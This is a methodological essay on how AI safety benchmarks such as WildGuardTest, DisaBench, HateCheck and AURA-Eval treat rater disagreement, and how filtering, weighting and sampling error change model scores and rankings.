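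*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardTest, the test set published with the guard model WildGuard. Three raters judged each of 1,725 prompt–response pairs on whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The team used the majority vote as the gold label and removed items on which no two raters agreed. On harmfulness, raters could answer "harmful", "unharmful" or "unsure", so this rule removed only items that received one vote for each answer. Items with a 2–1 vote between "harmful" and "unharmful" stayed in. Agreement on harmfulness was moderate (a kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses), so a good number of the gold labels probably rest on 2–1 votes.

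The team then ran GPT-4 on the items and inspected by hand those where its answer differed from the gold label. This can catch raters' mistakes, but not the ones GPT-4 also makes, because nobody inspects items where its answer matches the label. Any corrections would therefore tend to raise the measured accuracy of GPT-4, which was one of the systems compared on the test. They could also favour WildGuard, because GPT-4 had checked or supplied many of WildGuard's training labels.

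*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents behave when a task becomes risky, for example when a user asks an agent to send customers' personal data outside the company. The benchmark has 1,249 items, and language models judge what the agents do. To check these judges, the team sampled 251 outputs and had three people label each one for risk recognition, type of action or safety. The team dropped eight outputs from this check. In four of them, the scenario contained no clear user request, and the team also deleted these scenarios and similar ones from the benchmark. In the other four, the agent's reasoning or action allowed several defensible labels. Reviewers settled the remaining disagreements, including those over 11 outputs that had received three different labels. Because the team deliberately sampled outputs that divided the model judges, eight in 251 does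 not show how common such outputs are in the benchmark as a whole.

AURA-Eval also excludes outputs from its headline results when the judges reach no majority. Three judges choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" always reach a majority, so this rule matters mainly for the six types of action and the four levels of risk recognition.

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) measure harm to disabled people in the responses of three chat models. They wrote 175 prompts, which gave 525 prompt–response pairs. Each pair was labelled by two raters from a pool of four with relevant expertise and experience of disability. The two raters disagreed on 143 pairs (27.2%). A fifth rater, who did not know which model had written the response, called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe. The paper reports results for the 382 agreed pairs and for all 525, so readers can see how removing the contested pairs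 would have changed the results.

With only two ratings per pair, however, the agreed pairs probably include many that would divide a larger group.

### Why HateCheck removed whole templates

Most HateCheck texts come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which Röttger and colleagues filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Every group gets the same sentences, so wording cannot explain why a classifier is more accurate for one group than another. They removed whole templates because dropping only the 22 disputed texts would have left hate against some groups less well represented than hate against others.

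For example, suppose a benchmark applies ten templates to each of seven groups, and a classifier gets the eight blunt templates right and the two subtle ones wrong for every group. It scores 80% on each group. Now suppose raters disagree about the two subtle sentences only when they mention immigrants. If the builder removes only those two sentences, the classifier scores 100% on immigrants and 80% on every other group, so it appears biased when it is not. If the builder removes both templates for all seven groups, the classifier scores 100% on each group and the comparison stays fair.

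The drawback is that the classifier now appears perfect because the subtle sentences are gone. HateCheck dropped 151 texts on which raters had agreed in order to remove 22 on which they had not, together 4.4% of its texts. That was reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare groups, but the same rule could remove most of a test set with a dispute rate like DisaBench's. The problem also arises in agent benchmarks that build several versions of one scenario, since removing one version breaks the comparison with the others.

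### How filtering changes the mix of items

Keeping only the items that raters agree on favours extreme items, which nearly everyone considers safe or nearly everyone considers unsafe. How much it favours them depends on the agreement rule. The table is for a hypothetical set with five random raters per item, in which p, the share of the rater pool that would vote "unsafe", is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

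| Rule | Items kept | Kept items on which over 90% of the pool agrees | Kept items on which the larger side is under 60% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| At least four of five agree | 67% | 29% | 12% |
| All five agree | 33% | 47% | 4% |

The strictest rule more than doubles the share of extreme items and removes almost all the evenly divided ones. It changes a set of deliberately clear texts, such as HateCheck, much less.

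Filtering can also change the balance between types of content. In HateCheck, 45% of the removed texts were non-hateful, but so few texts were removed that the non-hateful share of the benchmark fell only from 31.8% to 31.2%. In DisaBench, raters disagreed on 33% of the pairs about denial of human rights and the same percentage of those about advice that touches on a person's disabled identity. This rate is only slightly above the average, so keeping just the agreed pairs would reduce their combined share of the set from about 19% to about 18%.

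Kim and colleagues single out pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) as the most contested categories because their kappas were lowest, at 0.09 and 0.18. But kappa also falls when nearly all labels are the same, so these figures do not show that raters split most often there. Counting the disputed items in each category would show a builder what a filter will remove.

Choices made before rating can have a much larger effect. HateCheck contains no section on humour, so a classifier that flags every joke about a protected group could still score well on it. A count of removed items does not reveal such a gap, so readers learn about it only if the builder says which kinds of content were left out, as Röttger and colleagues did.

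### How filtering changes the score and the claim

The table shows the percentage of responses labelled harmful in DisaBench, first for the agreed pairs and then for all pairs.

| Responses | Agreed pairs only | All pairs, with disputes settled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| Prompts about vision | 38.2% | 37.3% |
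| Prompts about neurodiversity and learning | 12.8% | 17.5% |

Removing the disputed responses makes all three models look about six percentage points safer, because the fifth rater called 40% of those responses harmful. The ranking stays the same, but it could change in other benchmarks if disputed responses are spread unevenly across models.

The comparison between disabilities changes more. Prompts about vision lead to harmful responses three times as often as prompts about neurodiversity and learning on agreed pairs, but only about twice as often on all pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rate is "nearly triple", which holds only for the agreed pairs. Removing the disputed pairs lowers the rate for neurodiversity and learning because the disputed responses in that group were judged harmful more often than the agreed ones. Someone deciding where to improve a model might set different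 priorities depending on whether they use the agreed pairs or all pairs.

The figures for all pairs depend on one person's decisions about more than a quarter of the data. The overall harm rate would be 12.8% if every disputed response were safe and 40% if every one were harmful. Counting each disputed response as half harmful gives 26.4%, the share of the original ratings that were "harmful". The fifth rater was an expert in attacking AI systems to find their flaws but had no experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose disability matched the topic. The overall harm rate of 23.6% may therefore be too low.

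When a benchmark tests a judge or guard model, removing contested items usually raises the model's measured accuracy. AURA-Eval compared the most common verdict of five judges with human labels on the safety of 84 actions. The verdict matched the human label on 79% of all actions, but on 37 of the 38 where the judges were unanimous (97%) and only 29 of the 46 where they were split (63%). The actions are grouped by disagreement among the judges, not among human raters, but the gap shows how much a validation result can depend on the clear cases. Reporting only the 97% would leave out more than half of the sample.

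A score on a filtered set therefore supports a narrower claim than a score on the full set. The 17.5% in DisaBench is the rate of harm among responses on which two raters agreed. It leaves out responses that only one of them considered harmful, so it does not estimate how often the models harm disabled users.

### Why developers disagree about agreement

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Two treated agreement between raters as a precondition for a useful benchmark. One, who had worked on evaluation for more than ten years, argued that a benchmark must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone is not enough. If different raters would have produced different labels, a model's score depends partly on who was hired. This developer had found reliability problems even in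 widely used image-recognition benchmarks, where the right answer is easy to check, and expected worse ones in safety benchmarks.

The other developer worked on mental health, where even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. It responded with training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of rating, which were very hard to schedule. The effort makes sense if much of the disagreement comes from misread instructions or overlooked details, as some of it did in *ToxiREX*.

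A third developer, who works on pluralism, saw low agreement as inherent to safety. People in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, so raters can understand a text equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful. On this view, a benchmark should cover the whole range of perspectives instead of pushing raters towards one answer. The developer also worried that safety benchmarks can give model developers a false sense of safety. Limiting a benchmark to items that raters agree on adds to that risk if readers assume that a high score also covers disputed harms.

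Both positions have practical difficulties. Group discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead raters to adopt the view of the most confident or senior person, and the final labels look the same in either case. Keeping each rater's first-round vote would help distinguish the two. Covering every perspective requires many raters from many groups, and the builder must still decide what counts as a pass when those groups disagree.

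Li and colleagues suggest that evaluations tied to a particular product can be adjusted to the norms of the people who use it. This could settle some disputes, because a counselling service for teenagers can set stricter rules than a general assistant, but it would not settle disputes among the teenagers themselves. The interviews are evidence that these views exist but not of how common they are, because the team recruited its five participants through professional contacts and social media.

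### How teams report disagreement

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. Teams that did more mostly used voting schemes and measures of agreement between raters. The 94% covers uncertainty from unstable models and data sampling as well as from labels, although Li and colleagues cite it as the share of benchmarks that disclose uncertain labels. It does not measure how many benchmarks filter their items.

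Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state whose values determine what counts as harm, and treat systematic disagreement between demographic groups as information. Neither voting nor an agreement coefficient shows how a model did on the disputed items.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found that many papers omit basic facts about how items were rated. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. Papers reported how the team recruited raters for about 90% of the tasks and how many items were rated for 86%. They published rating guidelines for only 34% and gave any information on rater training for 19%. They also often omitted agreement figures and whether anyone had settled disputes. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech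 were not clearly better overall.

Reporting was weaker when people rated model outputs than when they built datasets. Safety benchmark teams often do both, labelling test items and then checking a judge against human ratings of responses. The survey did not analyse safety benchmarks separately, but it suggests that their papers will give less detail about the second step. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that a team may have trained its raters or settled disputes without reporting it.

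The survey checked its language model's accuracy on 41 of the 61 papers originally chosen for the test. It excluded papers when raters could not settle how many rating tasks they contained, and complicated papers with more than three tasks. On the remaining papers, the model matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). The model may do worse on complicated papers, which the main analysis did not exclude in the same way. The survey's broad pattern is probably sound, but its exact percentages are less certain than the accuracy check implies.

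Teams also differ in what they let others re-examine. Röttger and colleagues published the ratings of all 3,901 HateCheck texts, so anyone can restore the removed ones or apply a different threshold. Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts and responses but not the ratings, to protect the raters' privacy. Other researchers could then have the responses rated again, but they couldn't find out which 143 pairs the original raters disputed.

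### Broken items and contested items

Items with defects should be removed or repaired whatever one thinks about disagreement. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for defects in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, environment and grading method, and rated a problem as major if it made the task unsolvable. Even a competent agent fails when, for example, the instructions say to sort records but don't mention the only order the grading test accepts, or when the task requires a program missing from the agent's environment.

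The audit found major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of those from 22 safety and alignment benchmarks. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks concerned grading, such as unreliable judges or tests that covered too little. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems across 12 prominent benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%. That sample concentrated on benchmarks used to measure capabilities, so the audit's error rate for safety tasks may differ. It would be hard to justify deleting 42% of a safety benchmark based only on the auditing agent's findings.

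Removing flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Some models also changed places in the rankings. The defective tasks had probably marked good solutions as failures, in which case the higher scores are closer to the agents' real ability.

Removing contested items can also raise a guard model's score if the model is wrong more often where raters disagree, but this corrects no mistake in the test. A higher average therefore does not show that the removed items were broken. The audit excluded benchmarks whose grading is inherently subjective, so its results are not evidence that removing contested safety items makes a score more accurate.

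Benchmark builders can distinguish defective items from contested ones by showing raters the suspected defect, repairing it and collecting new ratings. If the item lacked a user request or the grading test was wrong, people should agree once that is fixed. If they understand the repaired item and still give different answers, it is contested. Of the eight dropped AURA-Eval outputs, four came from scenarios without a clear request. There was no sound basis for judging the agent in those scenarios, and the team was right to remove them. The other four allowed several defensible labels for the agent's reasoning or type of action. Whether an action counts as asking for confirmation or proposing an alternative can be unclear even when everyone agrees that it was safe.

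Disagreement sometimes comes from the rating question rather than the item. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, point out that many benchmarks combine several criteria in one label. They separate offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions for causing harm. A post that quotes a hateful sentence to condemn it may be unsafe in its wording but safe in its intent. If one rater judges the wording and another the intent, they will disagree about the combined label, although they might agree on each criterion separately. The study tested language models and did not measure how much human disagreement this causes, but a benchmark builder can find out by asking raters about each criterion separately on a sample of disputed items.

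### When removal is right

Removing an item is right when it is broken and the builder cannot repair it. Repair is better when it is practical, because defects may be concentrated in one category or in the most complicated scenarios, and deleting the defective items would make the test narrower and easier.

Removing contested items is also right when a test is meant to find clear failures. HateCheck, for example, tests whether a classifier can tell "I hate immigrants" from "I love immigrants". If the classifier fails, its developer should not be able to blame a doubtful label. The same applies to a first check of a judge, because a judge that gets undisputed cases wrong is unfit for harder ones. Passing does not show that the judge can handle disputed cases.

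Removing contested items is wrong when the score is supposed to describe performance on everything that users send or receive, which includes disputed material. It is also a poor choice when raters split along group lines, because it removes the items in which one group sees harm and another does not. The remaining items may still be disputed, since an item on which one rater pool is unanimous can divide another.

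## Re-analyses of existing test sets: how splitting and weighting change model comparisons

When a published dataset includes every rater's vote, anyone can score systems separately on clear and contested items. Researchers who have done this found that scores fall steeply as raters agree less. Whether the ranking of systems also changes depends on the metric and on the number and weight of contested items in the test.

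### Scores by level of agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for this kind of analysis. The team collected 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and five American crowdworkers judged whether each one was offensive. To limit careless answers, the team included a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of these right.

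The raters were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. Divided tweets are more common in this set than on Twitter because the team picked many tweets on which five automatic classifiers disagreed. The team estimated that only about 12% of its original pool of 400,000 tweets would have split raters 3–2.

The team then used unanimous and 4–1 tweets to train classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. The classifiers had an F1 score of 0.860 on unanimous test tweets, 0.768 on 4–1 tweets and 0.574 on 3–2 tweets. Guessing would have scored about 0.50, because the team balanced offensive and inoffensive tweets. A classifier trained on a smaller set of 3–2 tweets did no better on other 3–2 tweets, scoring 0.567.

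Leonardelli and colleagues also re-examined OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most English-language entries had scored above 0.90. New crowdworkers re-rated 1,173 tweets, 30% of the test set. The team then left out the four weakest of the 85 entries and scored the other 81 at each level of agreement.

| Votes on the tweet | Tweets in the sample | Average F1 of 81 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 887 (75.6%) | 0.915 |
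| 4–1 | 173 (14.7%) | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 113 (9.6%) | 0.656 |

The raters were unanimous on three quarters of the sampled tweets, so an entry's overall score mostly reflects its performance on those. The team concluded that this probably helped the best entries score so high, and it recommended that test sets include more tweets that raters disagree on.

In the paper's table of votes, the correlation between the five classifiers' level of agreement and the raters' is only 0.16. Raters split 3–2 on 34% of the tweets that split the classifiers 3–2, and on 21% of those on which the classifiers were unanimous. The paper reports this correlation as 0.51, which suggests that classifiers could find divided tweets before anyone rates them. But the table yields 0.51 for the correlation between the number of "offensive" votes from classifiers and the number from people, which mostly reflects whether both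 groups considered a tweet offensive.

### Hard tweets and unreliable labels

A system may score lower on divided tweets because the tweets are harder to judge, or because their gold labels are less reliable and it loses points for correct answers.

Leonardelli and colleagues tested whether labels decided by a 3–2 vote are random. They replaced the labels of 900 divided training tweets with random ones and trained the classifier again. Its F1 across all test tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505, so the original labels carried information. They were less useful for training than unanimous labels, since adding the divided tweets to a unanimous training set lowered the score from 0.746 to 0.723.

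This control shows that 3–2 labels are better than chance as a group, but not how many of them are right. The useful signal could come entirely from clear items that landed in the 3–2 group by chance.

The re-rating of OffensEval gives a better idea of how unreliable the labels are. The new majority contradicted the official label on 75 tweets, and half of these were among the 113 tweets with a 3–2 vote. The two sets of human labels conflict on about a third of these divided tweets, but on only 3.5% of the others. Scored against the official labels, the new panel of five people would be right on about two thirds of the divided tweets, which is close to the entries' average F1 of 0.656, although F1 and accuracy are different measures. Much of the drop could therefore come from the labels.

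The fall from 0.89 to 0.66 in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* has the same two possible causes. That study compared models with one of three human coders and called a text ambiguous when the other two disagreed. Because there were only two labels, the third coder's answer on an ambiguous text was always the majority answer. The 0.66 is therefore the models' accuracy against a 2–1 majority. The main comparison had no fourth coder, so it doesn't show how well a person would have done.

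*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compares a language model judge with human raters on conversations that did not concern safety. Five people graded each turn, and the judge used the same scale. When all five agreed, which makes the human figure 100%, the judge matched their grade 63% of the time. When no more than two agreed, the judge matched the most common grade 34% of the time, and the human raters matched it 47% of the time. The judge's score nearly halved, but the gap between the judge and the human raters shrank from 37 points to 13. The comparison somewhat favors the human raters because their own votes help decide which grade is most common.

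### Rankings by level of agreement

The OffensEval averages do not show whether the ranking of the 81 entries changed on divided tweets. All of them could have lost the same number of points, or the best could have fallen behind the worst. Individual scores would not have been enough to tell either, because a score on 113 tweets has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran twelve language models on the full set of 10,753 tweets and reported each model's results by level of agreement. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now well behind the frontier, but the comparison shows how rankings can depend on the metric. The table gives six of the models' scores in per cent and their ranks among the twelve.

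| Model | Accuracy, 5–0 tweets | Accuracy, 3–2 tweets | F1, 5–0 tweets | F1, 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 (1st) | 59.9 (2nd) | 85.2 (1st) | 57.1 (12th) |
| Claude 3.5 | 92.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (1st) | 83.1 (2nd) | 62.6 (9th) |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4 (4th) | 58.0 (4th) | 81.4 (3rd) | 64.4 (2nd) |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 (5th) | 57.0 (6th) | 76.8 (5th) | 64.6 (1st) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 83.5 (10th) | 53.9 (12th) | 69.7 (10th) | 64.1 (3rd) |
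| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 (12th) | 54.3 (11th) | 64.0 (12th) | 63.2 (8th) |

By accuracy, the same four models lead on both sets of tweets. By F1, GPT-4o falls from first place to last, because F1 counts correctly identified offensive tweets but not correctly identified inoffensive ones. A program that called every 3–2 tweet offensive would score 62.4 and beat GPT-4o. The published scores imply that GPT-4 called about 76% of these tweets offensive and GPT-4o about 48%, compared with 45% for the raters' majority. GPT-4 thus ranks first because it called far more tweets offensive than the raters did.

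Accuracy has a similar weakness on these tweets. A program that labeled every 3–2 tweet inoffensive would be right 54.6% of the time, which is better than three of the twelve models and less than six points below the best. The models' accuracies span 15 points on unanimous tweets but only 6 on 3–2 tweets, so the 3–2 tweets separate these models less well, even though the dataset contains more than 3,000 of them.

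In some tests, the items that raters agree on do not distinguish between models. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how an AI agent should act when privacy conflicts with an urgent social norm, for example when it detects signs of violence in a neighbouring flat. Five raters judged each scenario. Eleven models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then chose between two actions. All eleven chose correctly in every scenario on which the raters were unanimous. In scenarios with a 4–1 vote, GPT-5 made no mistakes at either of two reasoning settings, and the others scored 83% to 94%. The difference is small, however, as these percentages are consistent with a set of 18 scenarios, of which most models missed two.

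Model rankings changed more in another part of the same benchmark. Models rated how appropriate an action was from 1 to 5, and their score was the average distance between their ratings and the human raters' mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the 77 actions with the lowest variance in human ratings and last on the 26 with medium variance. GPT-5 at its higher setting rose from eighth on the lowest-variance actions to first on the medium-variance ones.

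The small group of 26 actions weakens this result, as does the metric, which favours cautious answers on contested actions. When raters spread their answers across a five-point scale, the mean usually lies near the middle, so a model that gives middling ratings will be close to it whether or not its ratings reflect the dispute.

### How weights change the order

Suppose model A scores 95% on clear items and 55% on contested ones, while model B scores 93% and 65%. Model B has the higher weighted average once contested items carry more than one-sixth of the total weight.

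| Weight of contested items in the total | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| 16.7% | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 55.0 | 65.0 |

The models' order changes when contested items carry one sixth of the total weight. In general, if one model leads by c points on clear items and trails by d points on contested ones, the two totals are equal when contested items have a weight of c / (c + d), which here is 2 / (2 + 10).

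A builder can calculate this crossover before choosing any weights. If it is far from every reasonable weight, the choice of weights won't change the ranking. In the results from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 by 1.4 points on unanimous tweets and trails by 0.1 on 3–2 tweets. Claude would lead only if 3–2 tweets made up more than 91% of the total, even with 4–1 tweets left out. If the crossover is near the natural share, a small change in how the builder collected items could change which model leads.

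The mix of items also affects a model's score, even when its rank stays the same. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the tweets is 80.4%. If the tweets were spread across the three levels of agreement in the natural proportions that Leonardelli and colleagues estimated, and GPT-4o's accuracy at each level stayed the same, it would score about 87%. So two benchmarks with the same labelling policy can give the same model scores about seven points apart because one benchmark contains more items that raters disagree on.

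Results from a sample with extra contested items need converting in the same way before they describe the original material. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges change their verdict on an agent's actions when the safety policy is reworded. They drew 300 records from ASSEBench, an agent-safety benchmark in which each record has one human label under a strict policy and another under a lenient one. Records whose two labels differ, which they called ambiguous, make up about 10% of the benchmark but half of the sample, because an ordinary sample would have contained too few to study.

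Under rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, clear records accounted for 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts for the four main judges. That share comes from the balanced sample and would be larger in the benchmark itself, where clear records outnumber ambiguous ones nine to one. The rate of change within clear records does not depend on this mix. Rewording changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts on clear records beyond the ordinary variation between repeated runs, excluding answers from one judge that the researchers could not read.

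To weight items by their natural share, a builder first has to estimate that share, and having many people rate every item is expensive. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes a cheaper method. Several language models label every item, and the items they disagree on count as provisionally ambiguous. People then review a random sample, and the difference between their judgments and the models' is used to correct the total. If the models disagree on 14% of all items and 15% of the sample, while people find 12% of the sample ambiguous, the corrected share is 14 − (15 − 12) = 11%. The random sample is essential because disagreement between models is only a rough guide to which items divide people.

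The natural share also depends on the policy. When the same study rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the three coders' Krippendorff's alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Weights based on the old instructions would have overweighted disputes that the new instructions settled.

### Sampling error in a contested subset

Model B's ten-point lead on contested items looks decisive. But if the benchmark has 1,000 items and 10% are contested, the lead rests on 100 items. When the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

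√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or about seven points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.5 to 23.5 points, so model B's lead may be luck. A ten-point gap would reach statistical significance with about 183 contested items, and a test would need about 370 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

The crossover point is just as uncertain. If the true gap were one standard error smaller, about three points, contested items would need a weight of 39% for model B to lead. If it were one standard error larger, 11% would be enough.

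Models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the standard error of the gap between their scores. Suppose only model A is right on 5 of the 100 contested items, only model B is right on 15, and both are right or both wrong on the other 80. The gap is still ten points, but its standard error falls to 4.4 points, and the 95% interval no longer includes zero. Readers can do this calculation only if the builder publishes each model's result on each item.

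*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how far apart two real models' scores must be for a random sample of questions to rank them reliably on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The smallest such gap was about 6 points with 50 questions and about 4.4 with 100. Comparisons on contested safety items probably need larger gaps or more items, because the labels are less reliable than an answer key.

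The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable on small sets. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), intervals based on the central limit theorem, which treats an average as following a bell curve, can miss the true value too often when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the privacy benchmark, if GPT-5 chose correctly in all 18 scenarios with a 4–1 vote, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to always be right. A Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 82% to 100%. For a model with 16 correct answers, it runs from 67% to 97%, so the two models could easily be equally good.

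### More weight or less

Unreliable labels are a reason to give contested items less weight, because they shrink the measured gap between models. Suppose a gold label is wrong with probability e, and the models' mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. A true gap of d points is then measured as (1 − 2e)d. If a third of the contested labels were wrong, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to about 3.3, and raters would have to label roughly nine times as many contested items as clear, correctly labelled ones to detect it.

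*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this view for judges that compare two responses. In its simulations, all judges matched human choices 60% of the time but made their mistakes on different pairs. Judges that erred mainly on pairs with a clear winner ranked the models much less accurately than judges that erred on close pairs. A team choosing between two judges with equal overall agreement should therefore prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes on clear pairs.

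But the simulation assumes that every model has one true strength and that human choices on close pairs are nearly random. If people disagree about a safety item because they hold different values, their disagreement may not be noise around a single correct label. Giving such items less weight would then favour models that do well on items where people agree.

There are also practical reasons to give contested items more weight. If every model passes the clear items, as in the privacy scenarios, the models differ only on the contested ones, though some of those differences may be noise. The intended use can also matter. A moderation service might block obvious violations with a simple filter and send only doubtful posts to a guard model. The guard model then receives a much higher proportion of contested posts than a random sample of messages would contain, so those posts should count for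 more in its score.

But giving contested items extra weight makes the total less precise. In the example with 900 clear and 100 contested items, model A leads by 0.8 points when every item counts equally, with a standard error of 1.2. When the contested items count for half of the total, model B leads by 4 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Neither result establishes which model is better. The reweighted total is only about as precise as an equally weighted total from 120 items with the same mix of clear and contested items.

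Collecting more contested items is a better way to give them prominence. A test with 500 clear and 500 contested items would produce the same four-point lead with a standard error of 1.7. The builder can still combine the two separate scores into a total that weights contested items by their natural share, provided that the selection did not favour particular kinds of contested items. Most of the work is in rating enough material to find 500 of them. Models can help with the search, but choosing items by testing them against a model has its own side effects.

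Models can also be compared without deciding which contested labels are right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends calculating a result twice, once with every ambiguous item counted as 0 and once with every one counted as 1, and reporting the range. DisaBench's harm rates of 12.8% and 40% are the two ends of such a range. When two models are compared, only the contested items on which their verdicts differ can affect the comparison. Model A has 18 more correct answers than model B on the 900 clear items. If they give different verdicts on 20 contested items, the final result lies between model A leading by 38 answers and model B leading by 2. Model A therefore stays ahead under almost any choice of contested labels. If the models differed on 48 contested items instead, the number expected if their errors were independent, model B could lead by 30.

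Raters' votes can also serve directly as soft labels, which avoids a single gold label but changes what the score means.

### Which raters make an item clear

All these calculations assume that the items labeled clear are clear. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested a similar assumption for preference labels, which record a person's choice between two chatbot responses. The study shows how much a unanimous vote can depend on who votes, though it does not concern safety.

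Jha used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a separate label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha also examined 246 items from a second dataset, MT-Bench, that both the benchmark's builders and recruited experts had rated. Each group was unanimous on every one of these items, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of them.

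A benchmark builder using only the crowdworkers' votes or only the experts' votes would have classed all 2,885 MultiPref items as clear. The two sets of votes would have produced opposite gold labels on about 265 of these items. A builder who combined all four votes would have seen a 2–2 split on those items and classed them as contested.

Chance could account for much of the 9.2%, because two votes are weak evidence of consensus. If all four raters came from a single pool, and 80% of that pool preferred the same response on each item, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners on 11% of the items where both pairs were unanimous. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all the comparisons, so individual variation was large. Measuring how much the choice of pool adds would also require comparing two pairs of raters from the same pool.

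The six models kept the same ranking under both sets of labels because many of the opposite verdicts cancelled out. Jha warns against taking this as reassurance. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance that at least one would change rank is 86%, compared with 28% for six.

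The figure of 0.86 is rough because it assumes that changes in win rate are independent and follow a bell curve whose width Jha estimated from six models. Jha supports the method by noting that resampling the real data also gives 0.28 for six models. But the formula gives 0.28 only when the six models are evenly spaced. With their actual gaps, which range from 0.8 to 11.1 points, it gives about 0.6. The general point still holds because models that are closer together change places more easily.

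Safety labels also vary with the people who assign them. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators judged prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. Their verdicts matched the original labels on 72.5% of the prompts. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful request behind innocent wording, and on 7.0% of the others. Some of the original labels were produced automatically, so the comparison is not purely between two groups of people, but it does show that people often disagree with existing safety labels.

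Benchmark builders who report a score on clear items should state who rated those items and how many votes each one received. They can also send a random sample of the clear items to two new groups of raters, one from the original pool and one from a different pool. If the raters from the different pool reject the gold labels much more often, the items are clear only to the original pool.

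## Datasets built to contain contested cases

Most safety test sets contain contested items only because some of the collected material happened to divide the raters. A builder who wants enough contested items to score separately has to select for them. The builder can select by measured disagreement, using human votes that already exist on each candidate item, or by predicted disagreement, using a more easily obtained sign that people would disagree, such as a language model's estimate of harm or an expert's note that a case is borderline. Prediction lets a builder search far more material, but only human ratings can show whether people disagree about the selected items.

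### A predicted harm level

*PluriHarms* selected its prompts by prediction. It started from 5,692 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and policies. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote eleven variants of each prompt, at harm levels from 0.0 (benign) to 1.0 (clearly harmful), for a total of 62,612. In a series about guns, the variant at 0.0 is a request for the legal steps to buy a gun in the US, the one at 0.5 is a question about how private sales with no questions asked work, and the one at 1.0 is a request for a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns. The instructions allowed DeepSeek to raise the level by making a request seem morally wrong to more people, so the level is partly a prediction of how many people would object.

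A genetic algorithm then chose 150 variants. It altered and recombined candidate sets over 10,000 rounds, favouring those closest to a target mix. The target mix had 64% of the variants at levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, 1% at each end of the scale, and even coverage of harmful actions, effects and human values. No more than two variants could come from the same original prompt.

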